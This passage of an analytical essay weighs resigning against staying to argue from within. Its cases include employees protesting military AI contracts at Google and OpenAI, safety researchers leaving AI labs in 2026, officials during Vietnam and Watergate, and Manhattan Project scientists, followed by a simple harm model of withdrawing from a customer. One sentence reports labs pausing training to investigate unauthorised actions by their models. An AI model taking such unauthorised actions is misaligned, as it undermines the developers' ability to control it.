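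She then talked to the New York Times and joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign, arguing on its behalf against autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Google kept the surveillance wording until 2025, so her resignation had no visible effect on the policy. She did not expect one person to stop a large corporation, but said, "I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it." That is a reason to leave even if nothing changes afterwards.

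### Jack Poulson and the Chinese search engine

Jack Poulson, a Google research scientist who worked on search accuracy, resigned over Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China. The Chinese government set the conditions for entering the market, though it was not going to buy the product. Employees found a blacklist of search terms, including "human rights", in Google's source code, along with software that linked searches to users' phone numbers.

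Poulson learned of the project when the press exposed it on 1 August 2018. He asked his managers for an official response and waited for a company-wide meeting, but got no substantive answer there. He wrote in The Intercept (2018) that he then gave notice in a six-page document that he sent to the whole company. Some colleagues urged him to stay because Google might still reverse the decision. Poulson told The Intercept (2018) that he would have no chance of changing the decision once it was final, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact".

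During his notice period, Poulson met increasingly senior managers, ending with Jeff Dean, then head of AI research. Poulson says Dean argued that Google would censor only a small number of queries and that Chinese surveillance resembled secret American intelligence warrants. Google closed off documents about Dragonfly and stopped remote staff from watching company meetings on their own computers. AIWI also relays reports that the personnel department ordered employees to delete an internal memo about the project and tracked whether they had read the order.

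Poulson had not planned to talk to the press, but he changed his mind after the chairman of Google's parent company said that forms of censorship exist almost everywhere. In September he wrote to a Senate committee that some employees may have "actively subverted" an internal privacy review of Dragonfly (The Intercept, 2018). At the hearing that followed, Senator Ted Cruz repeatedly questioned Google's privacy chief about the project, and within weeks Vice President Mike Pence demanded that Google end it. Google said in March 2019 that work had stopped, and in July it told the Senate that it had "terminated" Dragonfly (Harding, 2019, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*).

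Poulson got the outcome he wanted, but he was one of many people pushing for it. More than 1,400 employees had signed a letter demanding an ethics review, 14 human rights organisations had objected, and none of this would have happened without the original leak. His contribution was to give senators specific allegations under his own name, which would have been hard to do while keeping his job. His colleagues were right that Google could still change course, though his departure may have helped cause the change. Google's decision was also easier than those in most of the other cases, because it had not yet launched the product it cancelled.

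### Caitlin Kalinowski and the Pentagon deal

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led robotics and hardware at OpenAI for 16 months, announced her resignation on 7 March 2026, eight days after the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She accepted that AI has an important role in national security and said she deeply respected Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

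Her public posts did not describe an earlier attempt to change the agreement from inside. She would have had little time for one, because OpenAI negotiated the classified deal in a few days. She called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). Altman had already admitted that the deal was rushed, so OpenAI could accept much of her criticism without changing the contract. OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path" and that it would keep talking to employees and others.

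OpenAI had announced its amendment on surveillance five days before she resigned, so her departure cannot have caused it, and no further restrictions followed. Her skills also gave her little leverage over the Pentagon's purchase of language models. She was OpenAI's most experienced hardware leader, at a laboratory where about 100 people were collecting data to train a robotic arm.

### Meredith Whittaker and Jeff Dean

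Meredith Whittaker, who ran Google's Open Research group, argued from inside the company for longer. Laura Nolan credits her with organising against Maven and writing the open letter. Whittaker stayed for another year after Google agreed to leave the project, and in November 2018 she helped to organise a walkout by 20,000 employees over sexual harassment and Google's handling of complaints. She helped to win an end to Google's practice of forcing employees to take such disputes to private arbitration, but Google did not adopt a general ban on military work. She left in July 2019, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

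Jeff Dean defended Dragonfly to Poulson in 2018, but in 2026, as Google's chief scientist, he publicly supported Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to him asking for the same red lines on Gemini, according to The Decoder. On 9 March, he and more than 30 other Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They warned that punishing the company would damage American competitiveness in AI, according to Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

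Dean signed in a personal capacity and kept his job. A chief scientist probably risks less by opposing the government's treatment of a competitor than a junior engineer does by opposing their own employer's contract. Dean's support did not stop Google from signing its own classified deal in April.

### The joint letter of 2026

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse to let the military use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

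The signatories were trying to solve a coordination problem. A company that expects its rival to accept the Pentagon's terms has little reason to refuse them, because it would lose the contract and the use would go ahead anyway. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* quotes their letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Employees could learn from the letter what their counterparts thought, though it had no power to bind either company.

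Early on, about 175 of the signatories worked at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. The total passed 200 on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and reached nearly 900 by 10 March. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at nearly a thousand. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that almost 100 OpenAI employees had signed by the time Altman announced his agreement, or within hours of it.

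The letter failed in its main aim, since OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on 27 February and Google followed two months later. But it was part of the backlash that preceded OpenAI's contract amendment.

### What researchers say they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated other researchers' work on two of three military applications, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). Those opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took on such work.

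| Application | Strongly opposed | Average rating | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 | Under 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 | 4% |
| Military logistics | 6% | 0.5 | 8% |

Thirty-one percent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Fifty-nine percent supported Google's decision to leave Maven, and 9% opposed it.

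Far fewer people resign than these answers suggest. Nearly a dozen people left Google over Maven, equal to about 0.3% of the almost 4,000 who signed the letter. Poulson believed about five had resigned over Dragonfly. An internal list named seven who said they had quit over the company's lack of transparency, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google employees are quitting over the company’s secretive China search project*. Even seven is only 0.5% of the number who signed the Dragonfly letter.

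The comparison is rough because neither project was a lethal autonomous weapon and the survey grouped threatening to resign with resigning. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and academics can promise to quit over a weapons contract with little risk of having to do so. Still, the gap is large enough that an employer would be wise to discount what staff say they would do.

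The survey also partly supports customers who do not want engineers to set the limits. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73, while the American public rated it at 1.56. Employees who object to military work may be right, but their views do not represent those of the average voter.

These answers are seven years old, and newer evidence concerns whether AI workers speak up at all. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers keep safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they fear for their reputations. If so, managers don't hear all the internal criticism, and a public letter may surprise them.

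### What gives employees leverage

Employees have leverage when the company would struggle to replace them, which is how Belfield explained the Maven protest's success. They have the most leverage when the disputed work depends on them. Laura Nolan's team was supposed to build infrastructure for classified work, so the whole team could have delayed that work by refusing, but one resignation probably could not have.

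Publicity can give a single employee much more influence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 169 million views within a week (Osterhout, 2026, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*). Public attention to AI risk surged, though chief executives' own calls for a slowdown also contributed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Publicity also invites attacks on the person who leaves. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job", which ignored his years at OpenAI.

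An employee who has already sold some company shares can afford to leave, but one who is waiting for a stock market listing has a strong reason to stay. In September, Anthropic was reportedly preparing for a listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Laura Nolan similarly said that Google's executives were not neutral about Maven because the company paid them largely in stock.

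Some companies may let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The claim comes from Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Someone who signs cannot explain why they left, and so gives up the publicity that makes a resignation effective.

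Those who stay and protest risk warnings or, like the five people Microsoft fired, losing their jobs. Gizmodo reported that a Palestinian employee at Google described colleagues receiving warnings "just for having empathy for Palestinians" when staff were objecting to the company's cloud contract with Israel. Layoffs across the industry add to the pressure, because anyone who loses a job now faces more competition for the next one.

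AI may further weaken researchers' leverage. Coxon told New York Magazine that researchers still have to give AI systems ideas and direction, but he feared that the research could soon escape human control. If models supply more of the ideas and direction themselves, a company will lose less when a researcher quits. Employees could then lose leverage just as they grow more worried about what they are building.

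### Do the most concerned leave first?

Google's history partly fits Hirschman's prediction that the most concerned members leave first and so weaken internal opposition. Wired reported that four of the seven walkout organisers had resigned by July 2019. Losing more than half of its organisers damages a campaign far more than losing 12 of its 4,000 supporters, and may help explain why Google's 2026 protest was so much smaller.

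But two of the four organisers said that Google had retaliated against them, so the company may have driven them out rather than lost them to better alternatives. Layoffs and the closure of Google's internal forums could also explain the smaller protest, even if the departures had no effect.

Anthropic fits the prediction less well. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, many of the most worried employees have stayed long enough to become senior.

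Coxon's departure also led others to speak. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier and planned to explain his decision at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that Coxon's post made him want to say more right away. Emigration from East Germany had a similar effect.

The prediction leaves out hiring. Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). A company with a reputation for caution can replace some of its departing critics with new ones. A proper test of the prediction would record employees' concerns before anyone left and then compare those who resigned with those who stayed.

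### The 2026 debate over leaving the laboratories

In autumn 2026 the argument over resigning spread across the most advanced AI companies. It mainly concerned the danger that the companies would lose control of their models, rather than misuse by customers, although some of the people New York Magazine interviewed had objected to military work. An engineer who leaves over a Pentagon contract hopes to influence the customer through the employer, whereas one who leaves because the employer is building dangerous systems stops contributing to the work they object to.

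On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. He concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public" with which to do good. But he argues that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' goal of releasing the next model. He also rejects the claim that each company must get to self-improving AI first because its rivals would be less responsible. He invites people to join groups such as LawZero, his non-profit, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, though he can also offer them somewhere else to do safety work, which many people who leave lack.

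Hubinger and Marks had made much of the same diagnosis a month before Bengio. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system aligned with human intentions. Marks explained that companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Benton describes his former colleagues' dilemma in similar terms. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He instead joined METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside.

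The strength of the replacement argument depends on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure removes some effort from the race, at least until Anthropic fills the post. When a safety researcher leaves, the race continues with one fewer person looking for its dangers. Bengio addresses his appeal to people who put safety first, and if they are the only ones who accept it, the companies will keep the staff who worry least. To answer this objection, he has to argue that safety researchers achieve more outside the companies. That is plausible for evaluation and public advocacy, but less so for work that requires access to unreleased models.

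People who stayed could point to some results from speaking up. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Hours before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Beatrice Nolan reports that, partly in response to such concerns, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

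## Officials and weapons scientists who resigned or stayed

Officials and government scientists faced the choice between resigning and arguing from within long before AI researchers did. They work for the state, so they often know more about what it intends than any supplier does. Enough time has also passed to see how some of their choices turned out.

### How often officials resign in protest

The best-known count of protest resignations is in Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975), which covers senior American officials who resigned in the twentieth century. An official counted as a protester if he publicly criticised the government between six months before he left and two years afterwards, and if the criticism was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable". Shapiro's critical assessment, *Book Review* (1976), gives the book's main figures.

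| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who did so | 20% | 41.7% |

Only 11.8% of the American protesters ever returned to government in any job, compared with 35.8% of those who left quietly.

These percentages describe very few people. The American ones fit about 34 protesters among some 390 resignations, which would mean that four protesters returned, one of whom regained his rank. Even so, the American gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The British percentages fit 42 protesters and 36 quiet resigners, and if two fewer protesters had returned, the quiet group would have had the higher rate of return. The British figures therefore suggest that protest did little harm to a career, but not that it helped.

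Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to where resigners go next. A British minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, which provides a platform and a political base. An American cabinet secretary who resigns usually has neither, and has broken an ethic of "team play". They proposed a constitutional amendment that would fill the cabinet with members of Congress, who would keep their seats. Shapiro objected that this would let presidents manipulate Congress with offers of cabinet posts. He also doubted that the statistics measured a penalty for protest, since a protester may not want another government job, or may lose the chance of one when the other party wins an election. Quiet resigners also returned about twice as often in Britain as in the United States, so protest does not explain all of the difference.

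The most famous American case shows how leaving and staying can work together. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also lost his job for refusing. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired Cox. Bork had considered resigning too, but told Congress that another departure would have crippled the Justice Department. He kept the prosecution team running and appointed a new special prosecutor. Shapiro credits the two departures with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, and Bork with keeping the investigation alive. Bork probably could not have done that so easily without the public outcry over the departures.

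Richardson was back in the cabinet by 1976 and Ruckelshaus returned to high office in 1983, both too late for Weisband and Franck to count. Resigning quietly can also preserve influence for later. In 1970 Anthony Lake and three other aides left the staff of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, over the invasion of Cambodia, but did not publicise their reason, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). In 1993 several young diplomats resigned publicly over American inaction in Bosnia. By then Lake was national security adviser, and two years later he led the White House effort to adopt a more forceful Bosnia policy.

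Some people object to protest resignations on democratic grounds. *On Resignation*, an article in *Armed Forces & Society*, argues that a top military officer who resigned over policy would undermine civilian control and probably fail to change the policy. Shapiro makes a milder version of this argument about civilian officials. He admires Dean Acheson, who left Franklin Roosevelt's administration quietly in 1933 over economic policy, because Acheson made his disagreement clear to the president and left him to answer to Congress and the voters. But voters can judge a policy only if they know about it, and in a secret programme an official's protest may be the only way they find out.

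### The doubters who stayed during the Vietnam War

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, tried to explain why the government's many doubters had so little effect on the war. Some never took part in the policy discussions, because senior generalists took over from the experts as the issue became more sensitive. Those who did take part went through what he called "domestication".

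George Ball, the undersecretary of state, was the main example. Once he had expressed doubts, his colleagues made him their official devil's advocate and periodically asked him to argue against escalation. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, and let the others feel that they had heard the opposing view before they escalated. President Johnson reportedly greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's superior called him "my favorite dove", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed the acceptance.

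The administration also used doubters to defend the war, because they were good at talking to critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his time on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to put a question mark after the title. A doubter who stayed could therefore strengthen the policy as well as fail to change it.

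Thomson thought officials stayed quiet, and stayed in their jobs, mainly to protect their "effectiveness", the mixture of skill, style and connections that gets them a hearing. They gave way on one issue to be useful on the next. Anyone who left would lose even a small chance to prevent "a few bad things from happening".

Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay in his 1970 book. He pointed out that a dissenter with an assigned role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount his arguments in advance. He also noted that as a policy deteriorates, officials believe more strongly that they are preventing something worse by staying, because having a sensible person inside seems more important when the government can do more damage. The officials with the best reasons to leave may therefore find it hardest to do so.

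This belief can survive almost any outcome. If the policy gets worse, the official can say that it would have got worse still without them, and if it improves, they can take the credit. Thomson allowed that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Several kinds of evidence could test such a claim:

- **Plans from before the objection.** Suppose that a draft order lists 40 targets, the dissenter objects to ten, and the final order omits those ten. That supports the belief, especially if the people who decided mention the objection. If orders regularly go out as drafted, staying achieved little.
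- **Decisions made without the dissenter.** Leaders should choose more extreme options when the dissenter is absent or has left, if nothing else has changed.
- **Use of the dissenter's presence.** If colleagues cite the dissenter to reassure Congress or other doubters, that counts against whatever the dissenter prevented.

A rough version of the second test is possible for Ball. American troop numbers in Vietnam rose by about 160,000 in 1965, 200,000 in 1966 and 100,000 in 1967. Ball left in the autumn of 1966, and escalation did not speed up afterwards, so the figures don't support the idea that he had been holding it back. But the test is weak, because there were limits on how many more troops the army could send, and Ball may have influenced decisions that these totals don't capture.

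A better candidate for successful voice comes from 1968, when President Johnson restricted the bombing of North Vietnam and sought talks. Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official who had turned against the war, wrote a memoir of how advisers brought Johnson to that decision, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised it as an "account-from-within". But Hoopes had supported the advisers' effort, and the Tet offensive and falling public support were also pushing Johnson in that direction.

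### Rotblat, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once that was known.

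Rotblat did not publicly protest when he left. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that the security service at Los Alamos had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that its details were invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, and the project continued.

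Rotblat later asked why others who shared his original motive had stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. His account relies on his memories of informal conversations decades earlier.

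Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory argued from within. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck told the War Department that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and destroy the trust needed to control the weapon. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. The committee's opposition was more qualified than its reputation suggests, and *False Dissenters* (2001) points out that abridged reprints of its report left out the passages in which the committee objected to an attack only conditionally.

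In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about atomic research, organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, which had 70 signatures, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. A panel of the government's leading scientific advisers had already considered a demonstration of the bomb and reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The petition went through official channels slowly, and Truman probably never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

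Rotblat ended his own part in the work, and the Chicago scientists put their arguments before the government, but neither course changed the decision. By the summer of 1945, the Chicago scientists would have had little leverage in threatening to leave, because their laboratory had already done most of its share of the work. If many scientists had refused to continue in late 1944, when Rotblat left, they might have caused a delay, but the order to keep silent prevented him from starting such a refusal.

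Both the scientists who stayed and Rotblat, who left, had more influence after the war. The Franck Report showed that people inside the project had predicted an arms race before anyone used the bomb. Szilard and other Chicago scientists helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, which Congress put under a civilian commission in 1946. Rotblat moved into medical physics and organised a travelling exhibition, the Atom Train, to teach the British public about nuclear energy. His work with Bertrand Russell led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including former colleagues who had stayed on the Manhattan Project, discussed disarmament. He and the Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

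### Recent resignations over Gaza and DOGE

Josh Paul spent 11 years in the State Department bureau that handles arms transfers, most recently as its director of congressional and public affairs. He resigned on 18 October 2023 because the Biden administration was rushing weapons to Israel for its war in Gaza. In his resignation letter, reported by WFDD (2023), he wrote that when he joined he had promised himself to stay only as long as he felt the good he could do might outweigh the harm. He left because he "couldn't shift anything", according to Middle East Eye (2023).

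Time (2023) called Josh Paul's resignation from the State Department a rare sign of internal dissent, but by July 2024 at least a dozen American officials had resigned over the war in Gaza. Military aid to Israel largely continued. When Paul resigned, President Biden was preparing to ask Congress for an aid package that Axios' *U.S. State Department official resigns over military aid to Israel* (2023) described as unprecedented, and Congress approved a large one in April 2024. In May Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because of Israel's planned assault on Rafah, but President Trump released it in January 2025. Many members of Congress and voters were also pressing for restrictions, so there is no good reason to attribute the pause to the resignations. Paul has continued to argue against the policy from outside government, and in November 2024 he announced a new lobby group,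 according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Resign from the State Department?*.

In February 2025, 21 technologists resigned together from the US Digital Service. The Obama administration had created the service to help agencies with important technology after the launch of Healthcare.gov failed. Trump turned it into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's effort to cut the federal government. Those who resigned were about a third of the original staff who remained after layoffs that month. They wrote that they would not lend their expertise "to carry out or legitimize DOGE's actions", and cited compromised government systems and security risks, according to Nextgov's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025).

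*Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE* (2025), an Associated Press report carried by WHYY, called the 21 resignations a "temporary setback" for Musk and Trump. Shelton (2025), in *US*, reports that Musk was undeterred and repeated his threats to fire federal workers. In June the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records, so the resignations did not stop the kind of access to sensitive data that the group feared. Musk had left the government by then, and DOGE had largely dissolved by November, but neither event can be traced to the resignations.

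The group also complained that many of Musk's recruits were ideologues without the necessary skills. If so, the resignations left sensitive systems to people the group trusted less. Its members might answer that DOGE would have ignored their advice while benefiting from their skills and reputation, much as the Johnson administration used its doubters.

### Civil servants who stayed under presidents they opposed

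Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, studied how career officials responded to President Reagan. She chose his administration because existing theories predicted that officials would strongly resist it. Reagan cut agency budgets, reversed policies and appointed loyal conservatives at several levels. Golden interviewed 70 current and former civil servants, mostly in 1990 and 1991, from four agencies dealing with road safety, food programmes, civil rights and the environment. She sorted their behaviour into exit, voice, loyalty and "neglect", by which she meant going along out of fear or indifference rather than conviction.

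Most of the officials cooperated. Those at the road safety and food agencies rarely objected and hardly ever leaked or sabotaged anything. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division argued with Reagan's appointees before decisions, and many later left or considered leaving. Those who remained presented the administration's case in court as strongly as they could, even when they disagreed with it. At the Environmental Protection Agency, a small group leaked documents and blew the whistle, but most of their senior colleagues disapproved.

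Golden found several reasons. Officials believed that elections gave the president and his appointees the right to set policy, the same argument the Pentagon made against Anthropic. Many also feared demotion or transfer and had few job prospects outside government. An agency's history also mattered, since the civil rights lawyers had a record of victories in court and were used to arguing, whereas the road safety agency had become cautious after public defeats.

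Golden's evidence offers little support for staying in order to moderate a policy. Appointees excluded career staff from meetings and rewrote regulations themselves or gave the work to outside consultants, so those who stayed often had no policy work to moderate. When Ruckelshaus, who had been deputy attorney general in 1973, took over the environmental agency in 1983, he consulted staff more. They cooperated as much as before, and their morale was much better. She argues that the harsher methods deprived the government of useful expertise and were not the only way to gain obedience. However, she measured officials' behavior and did not try to measure their effect on policy.

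*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) uses a mathematical model to study which officials leave. Policies are points on a line, and the president and a civil servant each have a preferred point. Each chooses how much effort to put into a proposal, and more effort makes a workable proposal more likely. The president picks the final policy, and the civil servant then either carries it out or quits. After an election, the process repeats once. Quitting does not change the policy the president has just chosen. It spares the civil servant from carrying out a policy they detest, but they can no longer shape later policy.

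In Cameron and de Figueiredo's model, a range of moderates are the most likely to quit. Officials with more extreme views may put up with a hostile president because they hope to shape policy under the next one. After power has changed hands several times, an agency may retain only extremists and people who don't care about policy. Hirschman, by contrast, expected those who cared most about quality to leave first. Real departures don't clearly match the model. Cameron and de Figueiredo cite research showing that more civil servants leave after a change of party, especially senior ones whose views differ most from the new president's. In the model, departures affect later policy because the agency loses people who would have worked hard on new proposals. But the model assumes that quitting cannot reverse the decision that prompted it, so it cannot show whether a protest would.

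### The resignations and objections that nobody sees

All these cases come from a record biased toward public resignations, which produce a letter, a date and usually a news story. An official who persuades a minister to cancel an operation may leave no public trace, because the operation never happens and the minister would rather not publicise the argument. The official also has a reason to keep quiet, since anyone who boasted would lose the "effectiveness" that Thomson described. Officials who stay and fail seldom publicise it either.

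Even a known resignation can be hard to classify. When Charles Frankel, an assistant secretary of state, resigned in 1967, his letter said only that he wanted to return to private life. *Official Resigns in Dismay* reports that, according to his associates, he was dismayed by Vietnam policy but even more disappointed that Congress had refused to fund his educational exchange programme. A researcher could count his resignation as a protest over the war, a protest over the budget or a return to private life. Rotblat's departure would also have looked like a family matter before he told his story.

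The bias can favour either exit or voice. People often resign after losing the argument, as Paul did, which makes exit look less effective than it would be if they left earlier. But people remember Richardson's resignation partly because Nixon later fell, and have forgotten many resignations that changed nothing. Memoirs are also biased, because officials who think they influenced events are more likely to write them.

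Researchers have tried to address this problem in several ways. Dowding and Kang (1998), in *Ministerial Resignations 1945-97*, collected data on British ministers who did not resign as well as those who did. For *The Loyalty Trap*, the sociologist Jamie Kucinskas followed American civil servants through the first Trump administration, so they described their choices before knowing how events would turn out (as she explains in Philosophy News). Taggart and Bedwell, in *Extending Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, interviewed staff at four public lands agencies and found that responses to controversial policies ranged from sabotage to dutiful work, and that outsiders would never notice most of them. Golden asked people about their colleagues as well as themselves, and one official admitted to lying under oath to protect his boss. But she found former officials harder to trace than current ones, and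 lawyers easier to find than other former staff.

A fair comparison would start with everyone who objected to a particular decision at the time, then follow both those who left and those who stayed. The State Department has something close to a list of objectors, because its Dissent Channel has let staff send formal objections to the department's leaders since 1971. Most of those messages remain secret.

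## What a withdrawal changes when another supplier is available

Many of the officials, engineers and companies that stayed with a customer they distrusted justified staying by saying that someone worse would take over if they left. Governments use the argument too. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Boris Johnson, then a British minister, defending arms sales to Saudi Arabia in October 2016 after allegations that Saudi forces had used the weapons for war crimes in Yemen. He told members of parliament that if Britain stopped, it would be "vacating a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples.

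The argument against withdrawing depends on two claims. The first is that another supplier will serve the customer, which is often true and fairly easy to check. The second is that the new supplier will be worse, which matters only if the current one is restraining the customer. If a developer has no influence over how an army uses its model, its withdrawal can't make things worse by removing a restraint.

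### A simple model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the two claims interact. One unit of harm is the amount an unrestrained customer would do in a year with the developer's system.

- *T* is the number of years under consideration.
- *v* is the share of the harm that the developer's influence prevents if it stays.
- *s* is the capability of the substitute, relative to the developer's system.
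- *w* is the share of the harm that the substitute's supplier prevents.
- *d* is the gap, in years, before the substitute arrives.

If the developer stays, the total harm is (1 − v)T. If it leaves, the total is s(1 − w)(T − d).

Suppose the period is three years and the developer would prevent a fifth of the harm by staying (v = 0.2). The substitute is nearly as capable (s = 0.95), and its supplier prevents none of the harm (w = 0). Staying results in 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units of harm. If the customer has to wait six months for the substitute, leaving results in 0.95 × 2.5 = 2.375 units, which is slightly better. If the wait is only about five weeks (d = 0.1), leaving results in 0.95 × 2.9 = 2.755 units, which is worse. The two choices result in equal harm when the wait is a little under six months.

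Changing the other assumptions can reverse the answer again:

| Assumptions | Harm if it stays | Harm if it leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month gap | 2.4 | 2.375 | Leave |
| Five-week gap | 2.4 | 2.755 | Stay |
| Five-week gap, but the developer prevents only 5% of the harm | 2.85 | 2.755 | Leave |
| Five-week gap, but the new supplier also prevents 20% | 2.4 | 2.204 | Leave |
| Six-month gap, over ten years instead of three | 8 | 9.025 | Stay |

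With a five-week gap, staying is better only if the developer prevents more than about 8% of the harm. A developer that cannot see how a classified network uses its model cannot tell whether it prevents that much, and it has a financial reason to overestimate its influence. The doubters who stayed in government during the Vietnam War were no better able to judge their own influence.

The ten-year case favours staying because withdrawal causes only one delay, while restraint prevents some harm every year. But this assumes that the developer's influence lasts. If the customer spends those years adding other suppliers, the developer will steadily lose bargaining power.

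A weaker substitute usually does less harm, because the customer can do less with it, but it can also do more. For example, a face-matching system that makes more mistakes may lead police to arrest more innocent people. The successor's product may also be better than the one withdrawn. The Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic said that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. If he was right, the capability figure s was above 1 for that work.

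### What the model leaves out

A developer's decision to leave or stay also sets a precedent, which the model omits because it assumes the decision affects nobody else's behaviour. When a developer accepts "all lawful purposes", the customer can tell the next developer that everyone else has agreed. The Pentagon had the opposite worry, that an exception for Anthropic would lead other developers to ask for one. A developer may therefore have reason to refuse terms it could live with in its own contract, because accepting them would make them harder to refuse in later contracts.

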